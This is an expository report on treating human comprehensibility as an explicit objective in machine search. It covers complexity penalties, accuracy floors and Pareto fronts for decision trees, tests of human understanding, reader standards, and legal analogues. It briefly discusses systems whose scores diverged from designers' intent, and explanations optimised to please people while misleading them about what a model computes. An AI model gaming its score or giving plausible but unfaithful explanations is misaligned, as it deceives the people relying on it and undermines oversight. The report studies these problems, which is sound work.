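# Human Comprehensibility as an Explicit Objective in Machine Search and Training

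## Searching for solutions, and adding comprehensibility to the search

Human comprehensibility is an explicit objective of machine search when the search procedure takes into account, as it runs, whether people will be able to understand the solution. In most machine learning, engineers specify what the result should achieve, and a computer tries and adjusts candidates until one achieves it well, without any check on whether a person could understand that candidate. This is fine for many uses, but Freitas, in *The Case for Hybrid Multi-Objective Optimisation in High-Stakes Machine Learning Applications*, notes that for decisions about surgery, loans and hiring, developers often need a model that is interpretable or fair as well as accurate.

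In this report, a search is any automatic procedure, including neural network training, that tries or adjusts candidates and keeps those that score best. An artefact is whatever the search produces, such as a model, program, proof, plan or physical design. Comprehensibility is how well stated readers, under stated conditions, can do stated tasks that require understanding the artefact.

### How a search reaches its result

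In most machine learning, the candidates are models. A model takes a description of a case, such as a loan application, and returns a prediction, such as "will repay" or "will default". The score is usually the training loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the right answers on a collection of past cases, so lower is better. For yes-or-no predictions, the simplest loss is the fraction of past cases the model gets wrong, and "error" below means that fraction.

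A decision tree is a model in the form of a branching questionnaire. A person applying one starts at the top, answers a yes-or-no question about the case, and follows the matching branch to the next question until they reach a leaf, which gives a prediction. In *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019) counted the possible trees for data with ten yes-or-no features and found 1,000 trees up to two questions deep, about 5.3 million up to three, and about 9 × 10²⁰ up to four. No computer can score that many trees one at a time, so the long-dominant programs, CART and C4.5, build a single tree from the top down and never revise an earlier question. The algorithm of Hu and colleagues instead calculates a limit on how well any tree in a family could score, and discards the family if that limit is no better than the score of the best tree found so far.

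Neural networks need a different procedure. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes them as layers of interconnected processing units, loosely inspired by the brain. Each connection has a numerical weight, and the weights together determine what the network computes. Training starts from arbitrary weights and takes a very large number of gradient steps. Each step calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. There is only one candidate at a time, but the procedure is still a search because the loss alone determines which neighbouring setting of the weights comes next.

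A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text, and it generates text by predicting one piece after another. Developers often train language models further with reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward for the outcome, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to higher rewards. In an example from Dharna and colleagues, a cleaning robot gains reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking the mug.

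### What an ordinary score leaves out

None of these scores measures how easily a person can understand the solution. If two models have the same loss, the search ranks them equally, even if one fits on a page and the other consists of a million numbers. If the larger model's loss is even slightly lower, the search selects it. Freitas observes that most classification algorithms (which sort cases into categories) optimise a single objective, typically predictive performance.

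Some ordinary scores do penalise size, but they do so to limit errors on new cases. Hu and colleagues note that statistical theory gives a better guarantee about those errors when the search limits the size of the model. This can produce a readable tree as a by-product, but the pressure to shrink the tree stops once smaller models no longer predict better, even if the tree is still far too large for anyone to follow. The counts above also suggest that a search that ignores size will tend to drift towards big trees, since trees up to four questions deep outnumber trees up to three by more than a hundred trillion to one.

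In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a program modelled on natural selection to configure a corner of a reprogrammable chip to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that set the functions and connections of 100 cells. The program kept a population of 50 strings, copied the best one unchanged into the next generation, and bred the rest by recombining and randomly altering the higher-ranked ones. Selection acted on how much the output voltage differed between the two tones, "and on no other criterion". After 5,000 generations, the circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and the circuit needed only 32 cells. Performance fell when Thompson held certain cells at a constant value, even though no connected path led from them to the output. He could only suggest possible mechanisms, such as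 interaction through the power-supply wiring. The circuit also had no recognisable modules, which did not surprise him because nothing in the set-up favoured them.

Dharna and colleagues collect 26 cases of machine learning systems that surprised their makers, many of which involve a gap between what the designer wanted and what the score measured. They chose the cases for being surprising, so the collection doesn't show how often such surprises occur. It does show that this gap arises in many kinds of system, and designers can easily leave their wish to understand the result out of the score. Some baffling results do become understood later. When the Go program AlphaGo played move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, some players thought the operator had made a mistake, but according to David Silver, who worked on the program, the move is now part of ordinary Go knowledge. Go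 experts had centuries of shared concepts to help them absorb the move, while Thompson's circuit had no such community to make sense of it.

Juliano (2019), in *Position Paper*, argues that a search that produces computer programs must consider legibility from the start, in tandem with performance, rather than leave it for later. He reasons that the way a search builds its candidates limits which programs it can reach, and that the measures guiding it may steer it away from the programs people find easiest to understand. Juliano reports no experiments, and his argument shows only that a search for performance alone may miss readable programs, not that it must. That possibility is still reason enough to examine how to change the objective.

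### Four ways to change the objective

One invented example can illustrate all of them. Suppose a search on 10,000 past loans finds two decision trees. Tree A has 7 leaves and gets 16% of the cases wrong. Tree B has 60 leaves and gets 14% wrong, so it is better on error alone. The number of leaves is used here as a proxy for comprehensibility. It may track human understanding poorly, but any other measurable quantity could replace it in the arithmetic.

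The bluntest change is to restrict the candidates. With a limit of 20 leaves, B is excluded and A wins. According to *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021), most algorithms that look for the best possible tree similarly limit its depth, partly because the restricted problem is much easier to solve. Hu and colleagues point out that a tree with eight leaves can have 429 different shapes, and only one is the complete tree, in which every branch is equally long. A program that considers only complete trees has far less work to do, but it sometimes adds useless leaves to fill out the shape. Human engineers also restrict their designs. Thompson describes conventional circuit design as breaking a system into parts that a person can understand individually, limiting how the parts interact, and repeating this at each higher level. He thought it reasonable to claim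 that his evolved circuit, which was free of such rules, took up significantly less silicon than a human design would, but he admitted that a genius designer might prove him wrong.

Somebody has to set a fixed limit before knowing which solutions it will exclude. A 20-leaf limit would rule out a 21-leaf tree with 5% error, and nobody would learn that the tree existed.

A penalty avoids this by letting every candidate compete and charging each one for its complexity. The search then minimises

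error + λ × complexity

where λ (lambda) is a number that the designer picks. Hu and colleagues use exactly this form, with the number of leaves as the complexity, and *MurTree* (2020) traces a close relative, which counts questions in place of leaves, to the original work on CART in 1984. At λ = 0.001, tree A scores 0.16 + 0.007 = 0.167 and tree B scores 0.14 + 0.060 = 0.200, so A wins. At λ = 0.0001 the scores are 0.1607 and 0.146, and B wins. The preference switches where the two totals are equal. B has 53 more leaves and 0.02 less error, so the switch comes at λ = 0.02 / 53, or about 0.00038.

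With 10,000 cases, λ = 0.001 means that an extra leaf must correct at least ten predictions to be worth adding. B's extra leaves correct 200 predictions between them, fewer than four each, so the penalty for adding them outweighs the gain in accuracy. *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT* (2020) interprets λ in the same way for decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules, and warns that if λ is too high, the search may return an empty set, which is simple but useless. Hu and colleagues also use λ to narrow the search. They prove that every question in a best-scoring tree must apply to at least a fraction 2λ of the data, or 20 of the 10,000 loans at λ = 0.001, and their algorithm uses this to rule out trees.

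Penalties can also be interpreted probabilistically. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) look for the model M that maximises p(X|M) × p(M). The first factor is the probability of the data X if the model is right. The second, the prior, is a weight given to each model before the data are considered, and it is larger for models that people find easier to interpret. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which the log of the prior acts as the penalty.

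Freitas (2004), in *A Critical Review of Multi-Objective Optimization in Data Mining*, calls weights such as λ magic numbers, which researchers tend to justify by vague intuition or by trial and error. He also objects that accuracy and simplicity are different kinds of thing, so adding them is meaningless. Interpreting λ as a price partly answers the second objection, since people routinely put prices on unlike things, but it doesn't answer the first. One proposed solution, the minimum description length principle, measures both the model and its mistakes in bits and minimises the total. Freitas replies that the number of bits depends on the choice of code, which is also arbitrary.

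Some people find it more natural to say how accurate a model must be than to set a penalty for each leaf. The third form of the objective therefore sets a minimum accuracy and selects the most comprehensible candidate that meets it. Lage and colleagues report that experts in many domains think this way. Suppose tree A is 84% accurate and tree B is 86% accurate. With a minimum of 83%, both qualify, and A is chosen because it is smaller. With a minimum of 85%, only B qualifies, so it is chosen despite its 60 leaves. With a minimum of 87%, neither qualifies.

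A very small difference in accuracy can thus decide the result, and on a small data set a difference of one point may be due to chance. Freitas describes a variant that ranks the objectives by priority and gives each a tolerance. If two candidates differ in accuracy by more than the tolerance, the more accurate one is chosen; otherwise the simpler one is. A tolerance of three points would select A, and a tolerance of one point would select B. Freitas prefers this to a weighted sum because it never adds accuracy to size, though he concedes that the tolerance is itself partly arbitrary.

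The first three methods ask a person to state a preference before seeing what is available. The fourth computes the whole trade-off curve, called the Pareto front, and lets the person choose afterwards. A candidate belongs on the curve if no other candidate is at least as good on both counts and better on one. A and B both belong, but a tree with 65 leaves and 15% error would not, since B is smaller and more accurate. The person can then decide from the curve whether two points of accuracy are worth 53 more leaves. Freitas argues that this is a far better informed decision than choosing a weight in advance. The method takes more computation, and it still requires a person to make the choice.

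Running the penalised search many times with different values of λ may take less computation, but it can miss part of the curve. An invented tree C with 40 leaves and 15.2% error would belong on the curve, because it is more accurate than A and smaller than B. But A has a better penalised score than C whenever λ is above about 0.00024, and B has a better one whenever λ is below 0.0006. Together those ranges cover every possible value, so no value of λ selects C. An accuracy floor of 84.5% would select it. Freitas makes the same point with three job applicants who score 9.5 and 5, 7 and 7, and 5 and 9.5 on two tests. No weighting of the two scores puts the all-rounder first, although many employers would want to hire that person. Searching size by size avoids the gap because it finds the best tree at each size, which is what the curve shows. *MurTree* handles its penalty this way, through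 a series of searches that each cap the number of questions at a different level.

Designers can also combine the forms. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a general recipe, which is to choose a class of models and then minimise the average loss plus a weighted interpretability penalty, subject to an interpretability constraint. The paper suggests setting the weight either from the user's own preference or by cross-validation, which tests models on held-back data. But cross-validation selects the weight that gives the best predictions on that data, so it accounts for the reader's needs only if they happen to coincide with accuracy. The recipe also doesn't specify what the penalty should measure. It could be a count of leaves. Lage and colleagues instead timed people as they worked out what a model would predict, and favoured the models that took them less time.

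## What it means for a person to understand a solution

Lage and colleagues measured one kind of understanding by timing people as they worked out what a model would predict. Someone who is quick at that task may still be unable to tell whether the prediction is right, or why the model makes it. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that many papers called models interpretable without defining the word. He concluded that it covers several distinct ideas, and that anyone making a claim about interpretability should say which one they mean. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a person can understand. Because this definition doesn't specify how to tell whether the person has understood, they proposed tasks to test it.

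Six abilities are worth separating. Each has a test, illustrated here with the seven-leaf loan tree from the previous section.

| Ability | What a reader of the loan tree would have to do |
|---|---|
| Predict the output | Take a new application and state whether the tree returns "will repay" or "will default" |
| Say what each part does | Put one of the tree's questions into ordinary words and say how it bears on repayment |
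| Spot errors | Pick out applications that the tree gets wrong |
| Predict the effect of a change | Given an application and the tree's answer, state the answer if the income were £5,000 higher |
| Know why it works | Name circumstances in which the tree would stop predicting well, and give the reason |
| Reuse the idea | After studying the tree, judge loans of a kind it doesn't cover better than someone who never saw it |

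### How the abilities come apart

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can use the input and the model's parameters to work through every calculation in a reasonable time. "Reasonable" is vague, but he thinks human capacity is so limited that plausible time limits differ by only a few orders of magnitude. By this definition, no type of model is inherently understandable, since a compact neural network may be easier to work through than a very deep decision tree.

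Doshi-Velez and Kim test understanding by forward simulation, in which people see an explanation (which can be the model itself) and an input, and must give the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In their counterfactual simulation, people see an output and say what would have to change to produce a different one. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, reverse the second task by editing the input and asking what the model will now do, which is easier to run on a large scale. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses this version to evaluate explanations of language models.

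In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave 1,000 people both kinds of task. Participants first ran a model by hand on one input, then said what it would return for a slightly different input, without blank boxes for redoing the arithmetic. Half the correct answers were yes and half were no, so guessing would get about 50% right. With decision trees, people got 77% right on both tasks. With logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, they got 64% on the first task and 62% on the second. With a small neural network, they got 60% and 54%, so they had learned very little from working through the network once about how it would respond to a change.

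People can do well on a test of predicting a model's output without understanding the model. They can copy the output if the explanation includes it, or give the true answer if the model is usually right. Hase and Bansal therefore tested people on cases that had not been explained, balanced the model's right and wrong predictions, required an answer to every question, and measured accuracy before and after people saw explanations. They tried five explanation methods on 32 undergraduates with some training in computing or statistics, and only two gains were statistically clear. LIME, which approximates a model near one case with a weighted sum, raised accuracy by 11 points on a table of personal data. A method that compares each case with typical examples raised accuracy on edited inputs by about 10 points. Even these gains are uncertain, because the paper reports 20 comparisons and about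 one in 20 would pass its threshold by chance. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped, so asking people whether they understand is a poor substitute for testing them.

Lipton calls the second ability in the table decomposability, meaning that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. One way to test it is to have several people describe the same part independently and compare their descriptions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, recommends this task. However, the descriptions can agree and still be wrong. In Lipton's example, the weight a model gives to vaccination when predicting flu may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. People who looked at that weight alone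 could all misinterpret it in the same way.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence that predicting a model's output and correcting its mistakes need separate tests. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model that used either two features or eight. Some could see the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But when the model priced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment far too high because it valued every extra bathroom at $350,000, people who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who couldn't.

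The likely cause is information overload. When the experimenters pointed out the apartment's odd layout, the difference essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that nobody can measure interpretability directly, only its effects on particular tasks, and that different features of a model may change those effects in different directions. Their participants were laypeople using a simple linear model, so the size of the effect may differ for experts. But a search that rewarded only simulatability could have chosen the display that made people worse at catching a mistake.

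A person can operate a model without knowing why it works. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A doctor could calculate the model's prediction for every patient without knowing this, and so might not foresee that using the model to decide who needs urgent care would take away the treatment that had kept the asthma patients alive. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) makes the more general point that two models can behave identically while one relies on sound reasoning and the other on a brittle shortcut. A suitable test of understanding is therefore to ask the person for predictions about unfamiliar conditions, where the two models would behave differently.

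Reuse is the most demanding ability because the reader has to succeed without the artefact. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention a study that measured whether a homework-hint system helped students do better on a later test. Go players showed this ability when they adopted AlphaGo's move 37 in their own play.

### Legibility and explainability

All six abilities concern the artefact itself, but when a language model writes a solution, there is also the model to understand. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes legibility from explainability, and either can occur without the other. A solution is legible if a reader can check whether it is correct, regardless of how the model found it. Explainability requires an account of how the model reached the solution, whether or not its reasoning was sound.

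Suppose a model outputs 8,051 = 83 × 97. A reader can confirm this with one multiplication without learning how the model arrived at the factors. With the loan tree, by contrast, anyone can follow the questions that led to "will default" but cannot tell from them whether this applicant will default, and the tree is wrong 16% of the time.

Kirchner and colleagues measured legibility by giving people 45 seconds to judge whether a solution to a school mathematics problem was correct. They acknowledge that many other measures are possible. For code, they list tracing what a program does, finding its bugs and summarising its purpose as separate aspects of legibility.

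They also argue that correctness matters more than understanding when the stakes are high. This is convincing for mathematics, where a solution is right or wrong regardless of what produced it. It is less convincing for hiring or lending, where people may object to the grounds of a decision even if the forecast behind it proves accurate. Lipton points out that accuracy scores offer little assurance that a model doesn't discriminate by race. To find out whether it does, someone has to examine what the model relied on.

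### Four hard cases

In a balanced decision tree with 10,000 leaves, at most 14 questions lead to any leaf, so a person can work out a single prediction in a minute or two. Reading the whole tree at ten seconds a leaf would take nearly 28 hours. Lipton notes that simulatability could refer to either the total size of a model or the computation needed for one prediction. The second measure also varies within a tree. In an example from Slack and colleagues, one tree needed 17 operations for one input and 32 for another.

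Whether the big tree is comprehensible thus depends on the question. Slack and colleagues imagine a defence lawyer who wants to verify a client's risk score and argue about how small changes in the client's details would alter it. The tree is comprehensible for this purpose because the lawyer needs to follow only a path or two. A regulator who asks whether a higher income ever turns an approval into a refusal has to compare leaves all over the tree, which makes it incomprehensible for that purpose. Doshi-Velez and Kim call the kind of understanding the lawyer needs local interpretability and the kind the regulator needs global interpretability.

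A reader given the rule "approve if 3a − 2b is greater than 10", but not told what a and b stand for, can still predict every output and knows exactly what happens if b rises by one. Slack and colleagues gave their participants inputs named only by letters, so that knowledge of the subject couldn't affect the results. Their experiment therefore measures how well people carry out a procedure.

The formula fails decomposability because its variables are unnamed. The rule looks sensible if b counts missed payments, but it may be illegal if b is the applicant's age. Naming the variables would fix this rule, but names help less when a variable is a complicated combination of measurements. Lipton observes that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs of that sort to perform as well as neural networks, which can work on nearly raw data.

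Suppose a program has confirmed that each line of a ten-million-line proof follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule, but no one can summarise the proof. A mathematician can check any line by hand, and she has good reason to believe the theorem, provided that the program is sound and the formal statement means what she intended. But the program has checked for errors on her behalf, and she may understand no more than before.

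Suppose a reader has a proof that a program has checked, but no summary of why it works, and she drops one of the theorem's assumptions. Rerunning the program will identify a line that no longer follows. This proof then fails, but the theorem may still be true, since another proof might succeed. Someone who knew why the original theorem held could often tell whether the new version does. Without a summary, the reader also has no method to take to the next problem. None of this may matter to an engineer who only needs the theorem to be true. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept that some systems need no explanation, because people have studied the problem well enough and validated the solution in practice.

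An explanation can be clear but false of the model. Suppose a lender's model refuses people by postcode, but the explanation attributes the refusals to low income. Because poorer applicants tend to live in the same areas, the two rules agree on 95% of applications. A reader who believes the explanation will predict the model's output correctly 95% of the time, and will probably feel well informed. The error shows up only in a test that separates the two causes. For example, if a tester raises an applicant's income and keeps the postcode the same, the reader will expect an approval, but the model will still refuse.

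This explanation lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Lipton describes a real system at risk of the same fault, in which one model chose actions in a game and another learned to produce explanations like those human players had given. Nothing in that training tied the explanations to the first model's decisions. He warns that optimising explanations to satisfy people may produce plausible but misleading ones, and compares this to admissions officers who cite "leadership" to disguise discrimination. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* therefore requires claims about a model's workings to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. *XALIGN* (2026) argues that faithfulness isn't enough, because an explanation can be faithful and stable but still useless to the person reading it.

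### What a search can score

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation for interpretability, which differ greatly in cost. Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and ideally compares the machine's explanations with ones written by people. Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks, often with laypeople. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and instead measures a proxy for interpretability, such as the size of a decision tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate after experiments with people have validated them.

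A search may need to compare thousands of candidates, which would take a lot of readers' time at the first two levels. If 20 readers each spent 45 seconds on each of 10,000 candidates, the work would take 2,500 hours. To score an ability, a search also needs a source of correct answers to the test.

A computer can check a reader's predictions of a model's outputs, and of how changes would affect them, by running the model on the same inputs. Researchers can also estimate these two abilities without testing a reader. Slack and colleagues counted the operations a model performs on an input and found that people became slower and less accurate as the count rose. The count is therefore a candidate proxy for both abilities, though a formula with few operations would score well even if its variables meant nothing to the reader. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trains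 an algorithm to do the reader's task and compares its results with those of people. If the algorithm succeeds, the explanation contains the necessary information, but a person may still be unable to extract it.

Experimenters can score how well readers spot errors by using problems with known answers, such as the school mathematics that Kirchner and colleagues used. When nobody knows the answers, experimenters can plant errors and count how many of them readers find, but readers who find planted errors may still miss the errors the model makes itself.

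Checking whether each part has a meaning is harder to automate. *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models* (Pan and Zhang, 2021) offers a weaker and a stronger mathematical definition of understanding. Under the weaker one, system A understands system B on an input if their outputs differ by less than a small amount δ. This is too generous, because Thompson's circuit would count as understood by anyone who can tell a low tone from a high one. The stronger one also requires each of B's intermediate results to come within δ of a step in A's own processing. Giving the right answer would then not be enough, but nobody can compute this measure when A is a human mind. Pan and Zhang point out that a person may recognise a written 4 in many ways, some of them unconscious. Their practical solution is to show parts of the network to a person during training and keep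 the ones the person finds meaningful.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* proposes replacing the broad goal of understanding with narrow uses, each with its own test. An X-ray can show a doctor a fracture without explaining the patient's overall health, and an explanation could likewise reveal one specific fault, such as a model that detects tennis rackets by looking for a player. This is good advice for testing, but the paper concedes that it is often unclear how to optimise a method directly for such a use, even when people can evaluate the result.

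It also leaves out much of what people want from knowing why something works and from reusing it, since nobody can list an idea's future uses in advance. Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly argue that in science we cannot fully state what knowledge is, so the best we can do is ask for explanations that we can turn into knowledge. Once the search is over, researchers can test whether readers know why a solution works and can reuse it by giving them unfamiliar conditions and new problems. Repeating such tests throughout a search would be difficult even with unlimited money, because a reader who has learned the idea from one candidate can no longer judge the next one afresh.

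## Whose understanding counts, and how skilled the reader must be

The result of every test in the previous section depends on who the reader is and what help they have. "The loan tree is comprehensible" is therefore true or false only relative to a reader standard, which consists of six conditions: the population of readers, their training, the time they have, the aids they may use, the task, and the pass mark.

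### Six conditions and a formula

Changing any one of the conditions can change whether the same artefact counts as comprehensible. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) provide some evidence for population and training in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, which tested people on four short programs about family relationships, written in Prolog, a language made up of logical rules. In a pilot at Imperial College London, 13 of 16 computer science students with a strong background in Prolog answered every question correctly. In the main trial at the University of Osnabrück, cognitive science students who had passed at least one semester of Prolog averaged about 4.2 out of 7 on the hardest program. The pilot was on paper and the main trial online, which may explain part of the gap.

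Most adults can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 with a pencil and a minute, but very few can do it in their heads in five seconds. The task matters too, because the apartment-price experiments showed that readers who predict a model's output well may still fail to correct its mistakes. The pass mark also matters. Participants in Slack and colleagues' study scored 77% on decision trees, well above guessing, but a bank whose staff misread nearly one decision in four would still have a serious problem.

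The conditions fit into one line:

C = the share of readers from population R who reach accuracy q on task T within time t, using aids A

The description of R should include any training, since trained and untrained loan officers are different populations. This is only a notation, not a published standard, but it makes a missing condition easy to notice.

Suppose a bank wants its loan officers to be able to tell applicants what the seven-leaf tree will decide, and whether a higher income would change the answer. It writes 20 such yes-or-no questions about unfamiliar applications (T). An officer must get at least 18 right, or 90% (q), within 15 minutes (t), with a printed copy of the tree but no computer (A). The readers are officers with two hours of training on decision trees (R). The bank will adopt the tree only if C is at least 0.80. It tests 40 officers and 34 pass, so C = 34/40 = 0.85,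 which meets the standard.

The margin is thin, because if exactly 80% of all such officers could pass, a random sample of 40 would still contain 34 or more passes about 29% of the time. The bank would need 37 passes to bring that probability below 5%. Readers can differ widely, as Lage and colleagues found with crowd workers, so a handful of testers would provide only weak evidence. The pass mark also has to be well above the score expected from guessing. A quarter of people answering at random would pass if the mark were 12 out of 20, compared with about one in 5,000 if it were 18.

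The bank can use the required share of 0.80 as a constraint on the search, like the accuracy floor described earlier. The search then returns the most accurate tree that at least 80% of officers understand. The bank cannot determine by experiment whether 0.80 is the right share, because that depends on how much harm the officers who don't understand the tree could do.

Muggleton and colleagues define comprehensibility slightly differently, as the average accuracy with which people from a given population can use a program to classify new cases after studying it briefly and without looking at it again. An average can hide readers who understood very little. If half the officers score 100% and half score 60%, the average is 80%, the same as if everyone scored 80%. With a pass mark of 90%, C is 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second. Muggleton and colleagues' first experiment also did not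 fully meet their own definition, because the program reappeared on the screen with the first question, so the students could look at it again.

### Michie's criteria, and whether machines can teach

A high C doesn't prove that the readers learned anything from the artefact. Perhaps 85% of the officers could have answered the questions from ordinary knowledge of lending. To rule this out, a tester needs a comparison with people who never saw the tree, and Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, built such a comparison into a definition in 1988. As Muggleton and colleagues recount, he proposed three criteria for machine learning:

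- A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it gets more data.
- It meets the strong criterion if it also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as written rules.
- It meets the ultra-strong criterion if it also teaches the result to a person, who then performs better than someone who studied only the training data.

Most modern machine learning meets only the weak criterion. A system could meet the strong criterion by printing 10,000 rules that nobody can follow, because the criterion doesn't require testing whether a reader understands them.

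Muggleton and colleagues knew of no documented attempt to demonstrate ultra-strong learning in the thirty years after Michie defined it. They first studied what makes a learned program hard to understand, using 78 of the Osnabrück students. The programs defined grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor, with each relation labelled only "p". Students answered seven questions about each program and tried to give p a proper name. Those who named it correctly scored much better, with 6.7 out of 7 against 5.2 for grandfather and 5.8 against 3.1 for ancestor. Recognising a familiar idea may have made the questions easier, but Muggleton and colleagues acknowledge that working through the questions may equally have helped students recognise the idea.

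The second experiment tested Michie's criterion on 43 undergraduates with a good background in Prolog and logic. The experimenters disguised the grandparent relation as a fact about invented chemicals, so that nobody could rely on knowledge of families. Metagol, a program that searches for logical rules to fit a set of examples, had already found the correct rules from the same examples the students would see. The experimenters randomly assigned 22 students to try to work out the rules themselves and then take a seven-question test. These students then saw Metagol's rules and took a second, equivalent test. The other 21 did an unrelated task before seeing the rules and taking the second test.

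Only one student found the correct rules unaided. Without that student, the first group averaged 1.76 out of 7 before seeing Metagol's rules and 5.24 afterwards. Practice could explain some of the rise, because the students had already taken one test. The other group had no such practice and still averaged 4.33, so most of the gain probably came from the rules. Five of the seven questions were yes-or-no, so guessing at those alone would earn 2.5 points on average. The first group's starting average was lower than that, probably because some students left questions unanswered, in which case it would understate what they could have managed.

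The result holds for readers who knew Prolog, on a relation that most of them already understood in another form. It still shows that a search can find a rule that people fail to find but can use once they see it.

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021), in *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning*, asked whether such teaching can also do damage. They defined the explanatory effect of a learned program as a difference:

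effect = accuracy after studying examples with an explanation − accuracy after studying examples alone

The explanation is beneficial if the effect is positive and harmful if it is negative. The program MIPlain learned rules for winning at noughts and crosses. Trials with university students, middle-school pupils and crowd workers found no consistent effect, perhaps because many adults already played well and the pupils found the explanations overwhelming. The experimenters therefore disguised the game as the Island Game, in which a player wins by controlling three territories on one island or three with the same resource. Every position in it corresponds to one in noughts and crosses.

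They recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and analysed results from 58 whose starting scores were close to the average. Participants first chose moves in 15 positions. They could win five of these in one move, five in two and five in three. Everyone then trained on nine more positions and learned which of two moves was right. Half also saw an explanation in words and pictures based on MIPlain's rules. Finally, everyone took a test with rotated and flipped versions of the original positions.

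In positions winnable in two moves, people who had seen explanations did better than those who hadn't (p = 0.028; chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time). In positions winnable in one move, explanations made no clear difference. In positions winnable in three moves, the two groups started level, but the group with explanations ended up worse (p = 0.005). After a strict correction for comparing three kinds of position, the loss would still be statistically significant, but the gain would not. A similar trial with students had only nine usable participants, too few to support a conclusion.

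Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with a "cognitive window", meaning that an explanation helps only if it is short enough to learn and easier to apply than solving the problem directly. Checking the one-move rule takes as much work as looking for the winning move, and the three-move rule is too long to learn. They treat a learner as someone who searches through possible programs, and count those programs as m^n × p^(n(1 + j)), where n is the number of rules in the program, m the number of rule templates, p the number of basic concepts, and j the most conditions a rule can have. With their values of m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, there are about a thousand programs of two rules, a million of four, and 34 billion of seven.

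The researchers used people's written descriptions of their strategies to estimate that the crowd workers could handle two rules and the students four. The three-move strategy needs seven. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers estimated and tested the limits on the same trial, so it needs checking on new readers and new games. Even if it is wrong, the same readers did better with one part of a learned program and worse with another, so a search that used only an overall score for the program would have missed the harm.

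### The readers that law invents

Neither Michie's criterion nor the formula determines how skilled the reader should be. Legislators and judges have long had to decide this, and they have chosen different readers for different purposes.

Patent law requires inventors to write for a specialist. An inventor receives a temporary monopoly in return for publishing the invention, and Article 83 of the European Patent Convention requires a description clear and complete enough for "a person skilled in the art" to carry it out. US law has a similar requirement. This imaginary person has ordinary ability, knows what is common knowledge in the field, and can do routine experiments. For an invention that spans several fields, the skilled person may be a team.

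The US Supreme Court considered how much work a patent may leave to this reader in *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023). Amgen had described 26 antibodies exactly but claimed every antibody that did the same job, and it offered methods for finding the rest. The Court allowed for a reasonable amount of experimentation but held that Amgen's methods amounted to research assignments. In the formula's terms, the reader's effort has a limit, though no judge has put a number on it. The task is also narrow, because the skilled person must be able to make and use the invention but need not know why it works. A patent on Thompson's circuit might meet this standard by printing all 1,800 bits, if the same string worked on other chips.

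Courts often decide contract and negligence cases by the standard of a "reasonable person" rather than a specialist. Rane (2024), in *Position*, proposes this standard as a goal for the behaviour of AI systems, and points out that the reasonable person is not the average person. Average drivers sometimes text at the wheel, which a reasonable person wouldn't do. By analogy, a regulator could require a bank to write explanations for an applicant who reads them with reasonable care, even if surveys showed that most applicants skim them.

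Some of the contract cases Rane describes concern how people interpret words. In *Embry v. McKittrick* (1907), an employee threatened to quit unless the company renewed his contract, and its president told him to carry on and not worry. The president later denied that he meant to renew it, but the court held the company to what a reasonable listener would have understood. In *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864), the court refused to enforce a contract that named a ship called Peerless, because there were two ships of that name. An explanation of a model can likewise lead a careful reader to a false belief or allow two sensible readings.

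Rane also distinguishes rules, such as a speed limit of 25 miles an hour, from standards, such as a ban on driving too fast in bad weather. The reasonable person is a standard, which judges apply case by case. When a search scores thousands of candidates, people can't judge each one, so the designer has to turn the standard into something like a rule, with numbers for q and t. Some candidates will then meet the rule but not the standard.

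Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives a person seriously affected by a decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so the loan tree might have to satisfy both a trained officer and an applicant who has never seen a decision tree.

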